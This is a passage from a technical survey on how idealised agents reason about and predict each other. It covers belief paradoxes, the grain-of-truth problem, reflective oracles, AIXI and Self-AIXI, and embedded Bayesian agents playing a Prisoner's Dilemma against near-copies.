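Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, restate the argument as a theorem about fixed points. Let *q* be the opposite of D. A state of Vane's has *q* if it leaves open some Squall state that leaves it open in return. Take any operation on truth values, such as "not", and suppose that Vane, in state *v*, believes that Squall assumes the result of applying the operation to *q*. Then the Squall states that *v* leaves open also leave *v* open exactly when applying the operation to "*v* has *q*" gives a truth. The operation therefore leaves the truth value of "*v* has *q*" unchanged, which makes that value a fixed point. "Not" reverses every truth value, so it has no fixed point, and Vane cannot hold the supposed belief when the operation is "not".

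In 1969 William Lawvere used category theory, which studies structures through the maps between them, to show that the diagonal arguments of Cantor, Russell and Gödel share one fixed-point lemma. Abramsky and Zvesper reduce the two-agent paradox to this lemma too. They join the two agents' relations into one that leads from Vane's states, through Squall's, back to Vane's. The same method covers longer chains, in which Vane believes that a third program believes that Squall assumes something about Vane.

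Forbidding beliefs that refer to themselves does not avoid the trouble. In 1993, the philosopher Stephen Yablo constructed a version of the Liar paradox without self-reference, using an endless list of sentences that each state that all the later ones are untrue. There is no consistent way to assign truth values to these sentences. Karimi (2018), in *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory*, does the same for beliefs, first with infinitely many pairs of players and then with a single pair over time. For example, Vane might believe every day that Squall assumes that Vane will have D on every later day.

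- If this assumption is ever true of Vane, it is still true the next day. On that next day, the Squall states that Vane leaves open must therefore leave Vane's state open, so Vane lacks D. But Vane was supposed to have D on every later day.
- If the assumption is never true of Vane, there is some later day on which Vane lacks D. On that day, Vane leaves open a Squall state that leaves Vane's state open. But this Squall state leaves open only states that will have D from then on, so the assumption is true of Vane after all.

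The second case relies on there being no last day. Philosophers still dispute whether Yablo's list avoids self-reference. Either way, an agent can't escape the paradox just by making each day's beliefs concern only later days.

Başkent (2018), in *A Yabloesque paradox*, presents a similar paradox and constructs a model in which the paradoxical statement is true. The model uses paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement. This makes the configuration of beliefs possible, but only by accepting the contradiction.

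### Languages that escape

A less drastic solution is to use Brandenburger and Keisler's positive language, which has "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes", but no negation. They prove that if the agents have finitely or countably many strategies, there is a model in which each can assume every possible statement about the other in this language. In any such model, the positive language can express that Squall might have left Vane's state open, but not its negation, D.

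The construction uses topology again. For every compact set of one agent's states, the other agent has a state whose assumption is that set, and every positive statement defines a compact set. Negation can turn a compact set into one that isn't compact, and D is an example.

Abramsky and Zvesper's version helps explain why this works. Operations built without "not" are monotone, meaning that changing an input from false to true never changes the output from true to false. By the Tarski–Knaster theorem, a monotone operation has a fixed point if the truth values form a complete lattice, as true and false do. The argument therefore no longer ends in a contradiction. They also construct complete models in several other mathematical settings, including one in which types and possible assumptions match one to one.

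Banning negation seriously restricts agents that need to reason about each other's mistakes. In the positive language, Squall can't in general form the denial of a statement about Vane. Game theorists who use complete models already accept some restriction of this kind, usually through topological assumptions. Brandenburger and Keisler leave open whether any logic has complete models for every game, can express rationality and belief in rationality, and yields the standard solutions of game theory.

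## Learning agents that try to predict each other

A level-2 agent never learns to predict another level-2 agent, because its prior gives the correct model zero probability. A wider prior might solve this. But if two agents, Vane and Squall, are both learning to predict each other, Squall's behaviour depends on its prior over what Vane might do. Vane's prior therefore has to include an agent whose prior includes Vane.

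### What a grain of truth guarantees

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat a game forever. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each move after every possible history. Each player knows its own payoffs, has credences about the others' strategies, conditionalises on the moves it sees, and plays a best reply to its beliefs, with later payoffs counting for less than earlier ones. In a 1991 working paper with the same title, Kalai and Lehrer say that a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategy the opponent has actually chosen. If both players' beliefs do, the players eventually predict future play accurately and play a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best reply to the other, or come as close to one as we like.

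To see why they learn, suppose Vane's prior gives Squall's real strategy a probability of 1/1,000. The prior then gives any sequence of Squall's moves at least 1/1,000 of the probability that the real strategy gives it. However long the game lasts, Vane's total log loss can therefore exceed that of someone who knew the strategy by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The excess can't keep growing at a fixed rate per round, so Vane's forecasts must approach the real probabilities. If the prior had given the real strategy a probability of zero, there would be no such limit.

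Once both players predict accurately, each plays a nearly best reply to what the other does. But they learn only about situations that come up. Vane might cooperate in every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma because it wrongly believes that Squall would punish one defection forever. Since Vane never defects, it never discovers the mistake. The theorem allows for this by describing only the moves that occur, which look like those of an equilibrium in which Squall would punish.

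### Why the condition is hard to meet

The condition is easy to satisfy if each player is already certain of the other's equilibrium strategy, but then neither has anything to learn. A prior can't give positive probability to every possible strategy, because there are too many. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies of players whose priors give positive probability to every strategy in the set.

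In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one small set of strategies works. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a fixed round, or forever, but switches to permanent defection as soon as anyone defects. After a defection, Vane expects Squall to defect forever, so Vane should too. Before that, Vane only has to decide when to stop cooperating. Its best reply is therefore in the set, whatever its prior.

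Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this no longer holds once we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the other if only one defects. Each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Vane gives almost all its credence to two strategies, 0.7 to "cooperate once, then defect" and 0.3 to tit-for-tat. Its best plan is to cooperate in round 1 and defect in round 2, then cooperate for good if Squall cooperated in round 2 and keep defecting otherwise. This is worth about 13.5, against 13.1 for the best strategy in the enlarged set. The plan isn't in that set, because tit-for-tat would not have defected in round 2, and the other strategies would never cooperate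 again after defecting. We can add the plan, but Squall then has to allow for it, and Squall's new best reply can also be missing from the set.

In matching pennies, this cycle never ends. Each program shows heads or tails. Vane wins 1 if the sides match, and Squall wins 1 if they don't. Suppose Vane has a list of deterministic strategies that Squall might be using. Vane's best reply is a program V that predicts Squall's next move from this list and shows the same side. If Squall knows V, its best reply is to run V and show the opposite side. This reply can't be on Vane's list, because V would eventually predict any strategy on the list, but it mispredicts this one in every round. If we add the reply to the list, V is no longer Vane's best reply, so Squall's best reply changes too.

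### Two impossibility results

The economist John Nachbar turned this difficulty into a theorem in papers published in 1997 and 2005. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise it. The theorem covers repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player can secure more by seeing the opponent's action first than by committing to its own. Matching pennies is such a game, because a player who sees the other coin always wins and a player who commits first can always lose. In these games, no set of strategies has all four of these properties:

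1. Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
2. The set stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as exchanging heads and tails.
3. For every strategy in the set that randomises, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
4. Each player always has a nearly best reply in the set.

The third property, called purity, seems harmless. If a strategy shows heads 60% of the time, "always heads" is a deterministic version of it.

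*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proves that in some very simple games, players almost never learn to predict each other even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium. The argument adds a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to each payoff. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails look exactly equally good. The random payoffs give an exact tie probability zero, so neither player randomises. If one player predicts the other's deterministic moves, it wins every round, and the loser would have moved differently if it had predicted the winner. At least one player must therefore be failing to predict or failing to play a best reply.

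We could respond by giving up the fixed prior. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, players keep testing their hypotheses against the opponent's recent actions, replace any that fail, and play nearly best replies in the meantime. These players don't need to start with the right hypothesis, but they must be able to arrive at it later. Reflective oracles are a solution that keeps the Bayesian prior.

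### An oracle that can answer at random

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it might be unable to compute. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined one that answers questions of the form "is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than *p*?", where M may consult the same oracle. For programs that always halt with an output of 0 or 1, an oracle is reflective if

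- it always answers yes when the probability is greater than *p*;
- it always answers no when the probability is less than *p*;
- it answers yes or no, possibly at random, when the probability is exactly *p*.

Suppose Vane queries the oracle on whether Vane will print "rain" with probability above 50%, then prints "dry" if the answer is yes and "rain" if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, Vane prints "rain" with probability 1 − *q*.

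| Probability of a yes, *q* | Probability of "rain" | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Always yes, so *q* = 1 |
| Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Always no, so *q* = 0 |
| Exactly 0.5 | Exactly 0.5 | Either |

The first two rows are self-contradictory, so every reflective oracle must answer this question at random, yes half the time and no half the time. If Vane's question used 80% instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 20% of the time, and Vane would print "rain" exactly 80% of the time. A logical inductor's price for a similar sentence only approaches its threshold.

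Vane could defeat the oracle if Vane could read *q* and compare it with 0.5, but it receives only yes-or-no answers. It can estimate *q* by asking repeatedly, but it can never determine *q* exactly. Leike and colleagues prove that this limit hides enough information to prevent any program from using the oracle to solve the halting problem.

The oracle is still very informative. To find the probability that Squall will print "rain", Vane can ask whether it is above 1/2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. With twenty questions, Vane can find the probability to within a millionth without running Squall. Vane and Squall can therefore each estimate what the other will do without the endless chain of simulations that arises when programs run each other's code.

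One more rule covers programs that don't always halt. Suppose a program prints "rain" with probability 0.3, prints "dry" with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer as though the probability of "rain" were some fixed number from 0.3 to 0.5. This rule gives every program forecast probabilities that add up to 1, even though no general method exists for determining which programs halt.

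### Why a reflective oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist by the kind of fixed-point argument that also established the self-referential credences of Christiano and colleagues.

1. Write down two infinite lists of guesses, one giving the probability that the oracle says yes to each question, and the other giving the probability that each program outputs 1.
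2. Revise the first list to fit the second. The probability of a yes becomes 1 if the guess for the program is above the threshold in the question, and 0 if it is below. If they are equal, any probability is allowed.
3. Revise the second list by one step of computation. If a program is about to flip a fair coin, its new value is the average of the guesses for the two programs it could turn into. If it is about to consult the oracle, the average is weighted by the guessed probability of a yes. If it is about to halt, its new value is its output.
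4. By an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, some pair of lists is among its own permitted revisions.

In such a pair, the second list gives the real output probabilities of all programs that halt, and the first list answers questions about them correctly, so the first list is a reflective oracle. The theorem applies because step 2 permits every answer at equality. For the contrary Vane, these include the answers between "always yes" and "always no", without which there would be no fixed point.

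The proof doesn't produce a unique oracle. For example, a program that never halts can have any value from 0 to 1.

### From best replies to equilibria

An agent with two actions can find the better one by asking the oracle a single question. It describes a program that outputs 1 with a probability above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff, and asks whether that probability is above one half. If the two actions are equally good, either answer is acceptable. The program can contain other agents that choose the same way. None of them gets stuck in a loop, because each asks the oracle one question about the others and then acts.

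Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents like these play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the questions they ask. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails with equal probability. The players' randomness comes entirely from the oracle, so it must give each player either answer with probability 1/2.

Other games have several equilibria. When a flood is common knowledge in the e-mail game, both programs can open their gates, both can wait, or each can open with probability 2/3. In the last case, opening is worth 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0, the same as waiting. Each equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle, so the choice of oracle also determines which equilibrium the players reach.

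### Priors that contain each other

These agents have a complete description of their situation, including the other players' programs, so they have nothing to learn. Leike and colleagues instead gave their agents priors over a set of possible environments. The set contains every environment that a program with access to a particular reflective oracle can produce, and it is large enough to include environments with other learners.

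First, a mixture of all the hypotheses, weighted by the prior, is itself in the set, because the oracle fills in the missing probabilities of programs that don't halt. Second, a program with access to the oracle can always play a best reply to such a mixture. An ordinary program might never finish comparing two actions, because if they are exactly equal, calculating their values more precisely never settles which is better. The oracle settles ties by answering at random. Squall's best reply to its own prior is therefore a strategy that Vane's prior includes, and vice versa.

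The 2016 paper concluded that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies immediately to repeated games that the players know. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its three authors, judge that the paper did not fully correctly state or prove this result. The 2016 paper didn't construct the set of strategies that the theorem requires, and it wrongly claimed that every player must know the others are Bayesian. The newer paper constructs the set, proves that it contains a strategy that can serve as a prior over all the others, and checks the theorem's conditions. It also extends the oracle from two possible outputs to any finite number, so the results cover games with more than two actions.

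The theorem for known games concerns players who repeat a game with computable payoffs and see each other's moves. Each player starts with this broad prior over every opponent's strategy and always plays a best reply. For any margin ε, with probability 1, play eventually stays within ε of play in an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round approach half heads and half tails, although Bayesian decision theory doesn't require either of them to randomise.

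This doesn't contradict Nachbar, because the set lacks purity. One strategy in the set goes through a list of all programs with access to the oracle. In round *t* it uses the oracle to check whether program *t* is more likely to show heads than tails, and shows the opposite side. If program *t* is deterministic, it shows a side in round *t* that this strategy never would. So no deterministic strategy in the set makes only moves that this one might make.

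Wyeth and colleagues give two replies to Foster and Young. The first is that their own theorem doesn't cover payoffs perturbed by arbitrary real numbers. This reply is weak on its own, because the players might still converge only for exceptional payoffs. The second is that the oracle can create the exact ties that random payoffs were meant to prevent. Suppose matching on heads pays Vane 1.01 and matching on tails pays 1. Vane is indifferent only if it assigns a probability of exactly 1/2.01, or about 0.4975, to Squall showing heads. Vane's forecast depends partly on how the oracle fills in the missing probabilities of programs that don't halt, so the oracle can make the forecast exactly 1/2.01. This reply is stronger, but it relies on the oracle doing something that no ordinary device could do.

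### Games the players don't know

Players who also have to learn the game may never reach an equilibrium, even if they play best replies and their priors give the truth positive probability. Leike and colleagues describe two such Bayesians who play matching pennies without knowing what game it is. One repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails and wins two-thirds of the rounds, while the other always shows heads and wins one-third. Either could win every round by changing its pattern, but each has a prior that makes it nearly certain it will get nothing ever again if it deviates, so neither tries and discovers its mistake.

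Thompson sampling avoids this trap by adding exploration. Vane draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current credences, and acts for a while as though it were true, instead of playing a best reply to all its hypotheses together. Then it updates and draws again. How long it acts on each draw depends on how much it cares about the future. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, about the next 7 rounds contain half of the remaining value, and the next 44 contain 99%. The periods have to cover a growing share of the remaining value so that Vane tests each hypothesis for long enough.

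| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| **What players know** | Their own payoffs and everyone's moves | Only what they observe, and not even that other players exist |
| **How they choose** | Best reply to their beliefs | Thompson sampling |
| **Result** | With probability 1, play comes to resemble a near-equilibrium | The probability that each player's strategy is a nearly best reply approaches 1 |

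The 2016 paper already contained the result for unknown games, which covers any computable game, including one long game that never repeats. Wyeth and colleagues keep this result but specify that the prior's probabilities must sum to exactly 1, because otherwise the player might never succeed in drawing a hypothesis.

"Nearly best" here means nearly best from the current position onwards. If Vane opens a floodgate to test a hypothesis and destroys the town, its later behaviour can still count as nearly best, because it is compared only with what is still possible after the flood. A cautious Bayesian might never have opened the gate, but if the gate had been safe to open, the Bayesian might never have found out. The theorem therefore gives little assurance where mistakes can't be undone.

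### Learning only part of a pattern

A grain of truth requires the prior to include the opponent's whole strategy. Vane might instead know a reliable rule about some of Squall's moves and nothing about the rest. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that a suitable predictor can learn such a rule even if no hypothesis in its prior describes everything else correctly.

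Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, predicts a sequence of bits by mixing the forecasts of all programs, with more weight on shorter ones. It can fail to learn a pattern that covers only some of the bits. Kusum cites a construction by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. The construction uses the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd-numbered bits, and the predictor never becomes reliably confident of the even-numbered ones. A normalised version, whose probabilities sum to 1, does learn patterns of this kind.

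In the reflective version, the hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle, and the predictor is one of them. Any program that uses the predictor's forecasts is then also a hypothesis. Kusum considers rules that give a lower and an upper limit for the probability of the next bit after each history. For the repeated bits, both limits equal the previous bit at even positions, and at odd positions they are 0 and 1, which allows any forecast. Moving each of the predictor's forecasts to the nearest permitted value gives another hypothesis in the prior, so the total log loss of the corrected forecasts can be lower than that of the originals by only a limited amount. The predictor's forecasts must therefore approach the permitted range, with probability 1, for any process that obeys the rule.

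The theorem also limits the total error. Let *B* be the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule, plus a constant. The expected sum of the squared distances from the permitted range is at most *B* × ln 2 / 2. If *B* is 100, this limit is about 35, so over an infinite sequence the predictor misses the range by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times on average. The constant is unknown, so these numbers are only an illustration.

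These rules can be probabilistic, such as "after a siren, Squall opens its gate 70% of the time". It was an open question whether the normalised version of ordinary Solomonoff induction can learn such rules. Kusum answers the question only for the reflective version.

The calibration result holds for every sequence of outcomes, not just those that follow a rule or are likely under some hypothesis. If forecasts are weighted in any computable, continuous way, such as by counting only those near 0.3, and the total weight grows without limit, then the weighted average difference between outcomes and forecasts approaches zero. Suppose Squall reads Vane's forecasts and outputs 1 exactly when the forecast is below one half. If Vane kept forecasting 0.4 or less, all of those outcomes would be 1, and the weighted average error would not approach zero. Nor would it if Vane kept making forecasts of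 0.6 or more, or any other fixed distance from one half. Vane's forecasts must therefore approach one half, and half of Squall's outputs must be 1 in the long run.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved related properties of logical inductors. Without extra conditions, they showed only that the average error keeps returning close to zero. Kusum showed that it stays close to zero in a setting where the predictor sees each outcome before making its next forecast. Kusum also built a predictor from whose forecasts every hypothesis in the prior can be recovered. These theorems are all about predicting a sequence, so they don't establish that players who know only partial rules about each other will reach an equilibrium.

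### Whether players can share an oracle

The theorems about games assume that every player consults the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and say it is hard to see how to justify it.

In the flood example, suppose Vane's oracle corresponds to the equilibrium where both open, and Squall's to the one where both wait. Both oracles are reflective, and each program plays a best reply to its own oracle's predictions, so Vane opens alone and scores −2. Vane may not be able to learn Squall's strategy even if the game repeats, because Vane's prior covers only strategies that a program can carry out with Vane's oracle. For any strategy, there is some reflective oracle that lets a program carry it out, so Squall's strategy could be one that Vane's prior excludes, which is the grain of truth problem again.

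The objection seems right, and it limits what the theorems explain. They were meant to show how players with separate beliefs come to predict each other, but the theorems assume that the players already agree on how to resolve every question about what they will do. This strengthens the standard model's assumption that agents know one another's information cells.

The assumption of a shared oracle is less of a problem in some cases. If Squall is an ordinary program that consults no oracle, Vane's prior includes its strategy whichever oracle Vane has. Two programs could also share an oracle because they use the same method to approximate it, just as drivers in one country keep to the same side of the road. Wyeth and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that members of a common culture or parts of a single mind might satisfy the assumption. They also think it is sensible for an agent that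 predicts its own behaviour to use one oracle for both itself and its environment. Kusum's single predictor doesn't need anyone else to share its oracle.

### Approximating the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that one of them is limit-computable. Their algorithm lists all possible questions. At stage *k* it has a table of answers to the first *k* questions, with probabilities in multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for *k* steps and checks that the table doesn't contradict their results so far. It extends the table to the next stage if it can do so consistently, and otherwise goes back and changes an earlier answer. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, and a real oracle gives a consistent table at every stage, each extending the last. The algorithm therefore revises each stage only finitely many times, and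 its answers converge.

Leike and colleagues compare such a procedure to an "anytime algorithm", which Vane can stop whenever it needs an answer. But Vane can't tell how close that answer is to the limit, as with anything limit-computable. A program that has printed nothing so far could print something on its next step and force the algorithm to change answers that Vane has already used. Even the early stages are enormous. Stage 10 has about 10³⁰ possible tables for just ten questions.

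A logical inductor is also impractical, but a program can compute each day's prices exactly, and the theorems describe those prices. Here, a program can only approximate the probabilities behind each move, and the theorems describe players who have the exact probabilities. If Vane stops the search after an hour and moves, it is no longer the player in the theorem. It is an ordinary program, so a Squall with a real reflective oracle would still have a grain of truth about Vane, but the theorems don't establish whether Vane would learn to predict Squall.

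## Agents that predict their own actions

The Bayesian players in the previous section forecast their opponents' moves but not their own. But if Squall bases its moves on a forecast of Vane, a complete model of Squall includes that forecast, so Vane needs some view about whether Squall has forecast Vane's moves correctly. An agent that predicts itself assigns probabilities to its own actions as well as to what it will observe. Some philosophers think an agent shouldn't do this for the action it is currently choosing.

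### The case against predicting one's own choice

The philosopher Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction". In its weak form, an agent that is still choosing can't be certain which option it will take. In its strong form, the agent should have no credence at all in any of its options, not even 0.5. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends both against the objections that Rabinowicz raised in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*

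To illustrate Levi's argument, suppose Vane is deciding whether to open its floodgate, where opening is worth 10 and waiting is worth 4.

1. Vane's credence that it will open equals the highest price it would pay for a bet on opening, divided by the prize.
2. Someone offers Vane a ticket that pays 5 if Vane opens. Vane now has four options, because it can open or wait, with or without the ticket.
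3. Opening with the ticket is worth 15 minus the price. At any price up to 5, no other option is better.
4. Vane would therefore pay the full 5, so its credence is 1 that it will open and 0 that it will wait.
5. By the weak form of the thesis, something an agent is certain it won't do is not one of its options.
6. Opening is therefore Vane's only option. The same reasoning removes the inferior options from every decision, so the principles of rational choice never rule anything out.
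7. Those principles should sometimes rule out something the agent could have done, so Vane should have no credence in its own choice.

Levi doesn't claim that such credences are contradictory. Vane could have them while it deliberates, but he thinks they would be useless to it.

Rabinowicz objects to step 4. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he might stay in his lane. Similarly, Vane may be willing to open the gate and buy the ticket, but unwilling to buy the ticket if it might wait, because the ticket costs 5 and pays at most 5. Levi answers that the combination is one of Vane's options, so Vane has no reason to doubt that it can carry out both parts. He adds that if Vane considers the ticket separately, it is no longer deliberating about the gate.

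Step 1 is more open to objection. Rabinowicz accepts that bets can't measure Vane's credence here, because the offer of a bet gives Vane a new reason to act. If a ticket on waiting offers a profit of 7, Vane does best to buy it and wait, whether the ticket costs 1 or 1,000. Wolfgang Spohn had noticed the same effect and used it to argue for the strong thesis. But the effect doesn't show that Vane has no credence, just as a hot thermometer's failure to measure the temperature of a drop of water doesn't show that the drop has no temperature.

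Rabinowicz describes a bet that would work in theory. Vane commits to either buying or selling, at a fixed price, a ticket that pays $100 if Vane opens, without knowing which the other party will demand. This gives Vane no motive to open or to wait. If Vane judges the commitment by its worst expected result, it will accept only a price that matches its credence, such as $45 for a credence of 0.45.

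Spohn also argues, more simply, that an agent chooses the act it likes best, however probable that act is, so the probability doesn't affect the choice. Rabinowicz replies that Vane may have had good evidence yesterday about what it would do today, and starting to deliberate doesn't undermine that evidence. The credence can also be useful, because Vane can spend less time on options it is unlikely to take. And it helps explain why some decisions are unstable. In the Death in Damascus puzzle, a man believes that Death has predicted which of two cities he will choose and is waiting there. The more he inclines towards Damascus, the more likely it is that Death is there, and the better the other city looks.

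The strong thesis also rules out some credences about other agents' acts. Suppose Vane thinks Squall will open its gate with probability 0.9 if Vane opens and 0.1 if Vane waits, and has an overall credence of 0.6 that Squall will open. The probability rules then fix Vane's credence in its own opening at (0.6 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.625. So if Vane has no credence in its own move, it can have none in Squall's either. Levi accepts consequences of this kind, and concludes that Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted the agent's choice, is not a proper decision problem. Credences about other agents' moves seem too much to give up for agents whose main task is to predict each other.

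Other critics agree that the betting argument fails. *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) attributes the failure to a flawed model of how to measure belief, and Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), rejects the betting argument and most of the others. Liu and Price (2018), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, consider the dispute largely terminological. That seems right, at least for programs, because we can check whether a program assigns probabilities to its own actions and how it uses those probabilities.

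### AIXI and Self-AIXI

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, assigns no such probabilities. It uses Solomonoff induction to weigh a very wide class of possible environments and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. An environment takes an action as input and returns a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. AIXI's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is not part of any environment it considers. An environment that contains a second AIXI is also outside the class, so AIXI has no grain of truth about other agents like itself.

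Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a second set of hypotheses, about its own policy. It chooses only its next action and predicts its later ones. Suppose that starting a repair today gives a reward of −1 and finishing it tomorrow gives 10. AIXI plans to do both and expects a total of 9. If Self-AIXI gives itself only a 5% chance of finishing, it values starting at 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5, so it doesn't start. That would be sensible for an agent that abandons its repairs, but Self-AIXI would finish this one if it started, since finishing would then be worth 10. It never learns this because it never starts.

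Self-AIXI usually does better than this. Its history is full of choices that looked best at the time, so its self-model can learn to expect more of them, and a series of one-step choices comes to resemble a long plan. Catt and colleagues proved that its behaviour approaches AIXI's, but only under additional assumptions, which are needed because the improvement depends on what the self-model can learn. One assumption is that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among those it considers. They left open whether any suitable class of policies meets this condition. Wyeth and colleagues later used a reflective oracle to construct one that does.

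In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue that Self-AIXI still treats itself as separate from its world, because it keeps its beliefs about itself apart from its beliefs about everything else. They propose embedded Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses are entire universes that each assign probabilities to both the agent's actions and its percepts.

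| | Credences about its own actions | What it learns from taking an action, before seeing the result |
|---|---|---|
| **AIXI** | None | Nothing |
| **Self-AIXI** | Separate from its credences about the environment | Something about its own policy |
| **Embedded Bayesian agent** | Joint with its credences about the environment | Possibly something about both |

Let *w*(*λ* | *h*) be the agent's credence in universe *λ* after the history *h*. When the agent takes action *a*, the credence becomes

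*w*(*λ* | *h*, *a*) = *w*(*λ* | *h*) × *λ*(*a* | *h*) / *ρ*(*a* | *h*),

where *λ*(*a* | *h*) is the probability that *λ* gave to the action, and *ρ*(*a* | *h*) is the average of these probabilities over all the universes, weighted by credence. The agent then updates on the percept in the same way. This is just conditionalisation, with the agent's own action as evidence alongside what it observes.

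The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, predicting each percept from the history and the action. Meulemans and colleagues call this an embedded best response. It does not use the agent's forecasts of its own actions, which is close to Spohn's view that such forecasts should play no role in choosing. In simpler versions, such as Self-AIXI, the agent plans a few steps ahead and relies on its self-model for later steps.

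### A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

Suppose Squall runs a slightly altered copy of Vane's program, and the two play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Unlike FairBot, neither program can read the other's code. Vane considers four universes, and the table gives two priors it might have over them.

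| Universe | Prior with a link | Prior without a link |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| **Both defect** | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| **Only Vane cooperates** | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| **Only Squall cooperates** | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Neither program's move affects the other's in any of these universes. Under the first prior, though, Vane's move is evidence about which universe it is in. If Vane cooperates, only the first and third universes remain possible, and its credence that Squall cooperates rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. Cooperating is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If Vane defects, its credence that Squall also defects is 0.9, so defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. Vane cooperates because 2.7 is greater than 1.4.

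More generally, let *p* be the probability that the two moves match. Cooperating is worth 3*p*, and defecting is worth *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 0.71. This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory. It recommends the action with the highest expected payoff, given that the agent takes it.

Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. Vane's move has no effect on Squall's, so Vane should assign the same credence *q* to Squall cooperating whichever action it considers. Cooperating is then worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*. Defecting is better by 1 + *q*, however similar the programs are.

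Evidential theorists correctly observe that, against near-copies that match them 90% of the time, programs that cooperate earn an average of 2.7, while programs that defect earn 1.4. Causal theorists correctly reply that the cooperators did better because they met more cooperative opponents, and that each would have earned still more by defecting against the opponent it actually had. The two sides agree that someone writing both programs should make them cooperate, because her decision affects both moves. They still disagree about what an existing program should do when it faces an existing copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential rule because it opens new ways to cooperate and because current sequence models estimate conditional probabilities. Those are reasons to study the rule, but they don't show that the causal theorist is wrong about Vane's case.

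The two programs' moves may be linked because the programs share an origin, such as the same underlying model, or because they arrived separately at similar solutions to the same problem. Meulemans and colleagues measure the link by comparing the probability of a pair of behaviours with the probability it would have if the two were independent. For "both cooperate", the log ratio is log₂(0.45/0.25), or 0.85 bits. The probability-weighted average over the four universes, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between Vane's policy and its environment. Without any link, as in the second prior, an embedded agent makes the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian one. Under that prior, Vane would defect, because cooperating would be worth 1.5 and defecting 3.

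A preference for simple hypotheses creates some of this link automatically. A universe with two copies of one long program has a much shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs of that length, so it gets more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the mutual information is always positive under a Solomonoff prior. It may still be too small to change the decision. If the moves match with probability 0.6, the mutual information is about 0.03 bits, and Vane should defect even by evidential reasoning, since cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 2.6.

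### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of this game. Meulemans and colleagues define two other kinds of equilibrium, drawing on Spohn's later work on games whose players see their choices as dependent on each other.

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of other agents. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each policy is a best response given the actual similarities between agents. Defining an embedded equilibrium requires an agreed method for working out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. A Nash equilibrium also requires such a method, which is to hold every other agent's policy fixed.

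The convergence theorem shows that if an agent's prior has a grain of truth about its universe, its predictions of both its percepts and its own actions approach the real probabilities, with probability 1. It also shows that if several such agents repeat a game whose payoffs they know, and see each other's moves, their play eventually comes as close as we like to a subjective embedded equilibrium. Their play approaches an embedded equilibrium only under additional conditions. In unknown games where each agent sees something different, the theorem gives a weaker kind of subjective equilibrium that allows for correlated private information.

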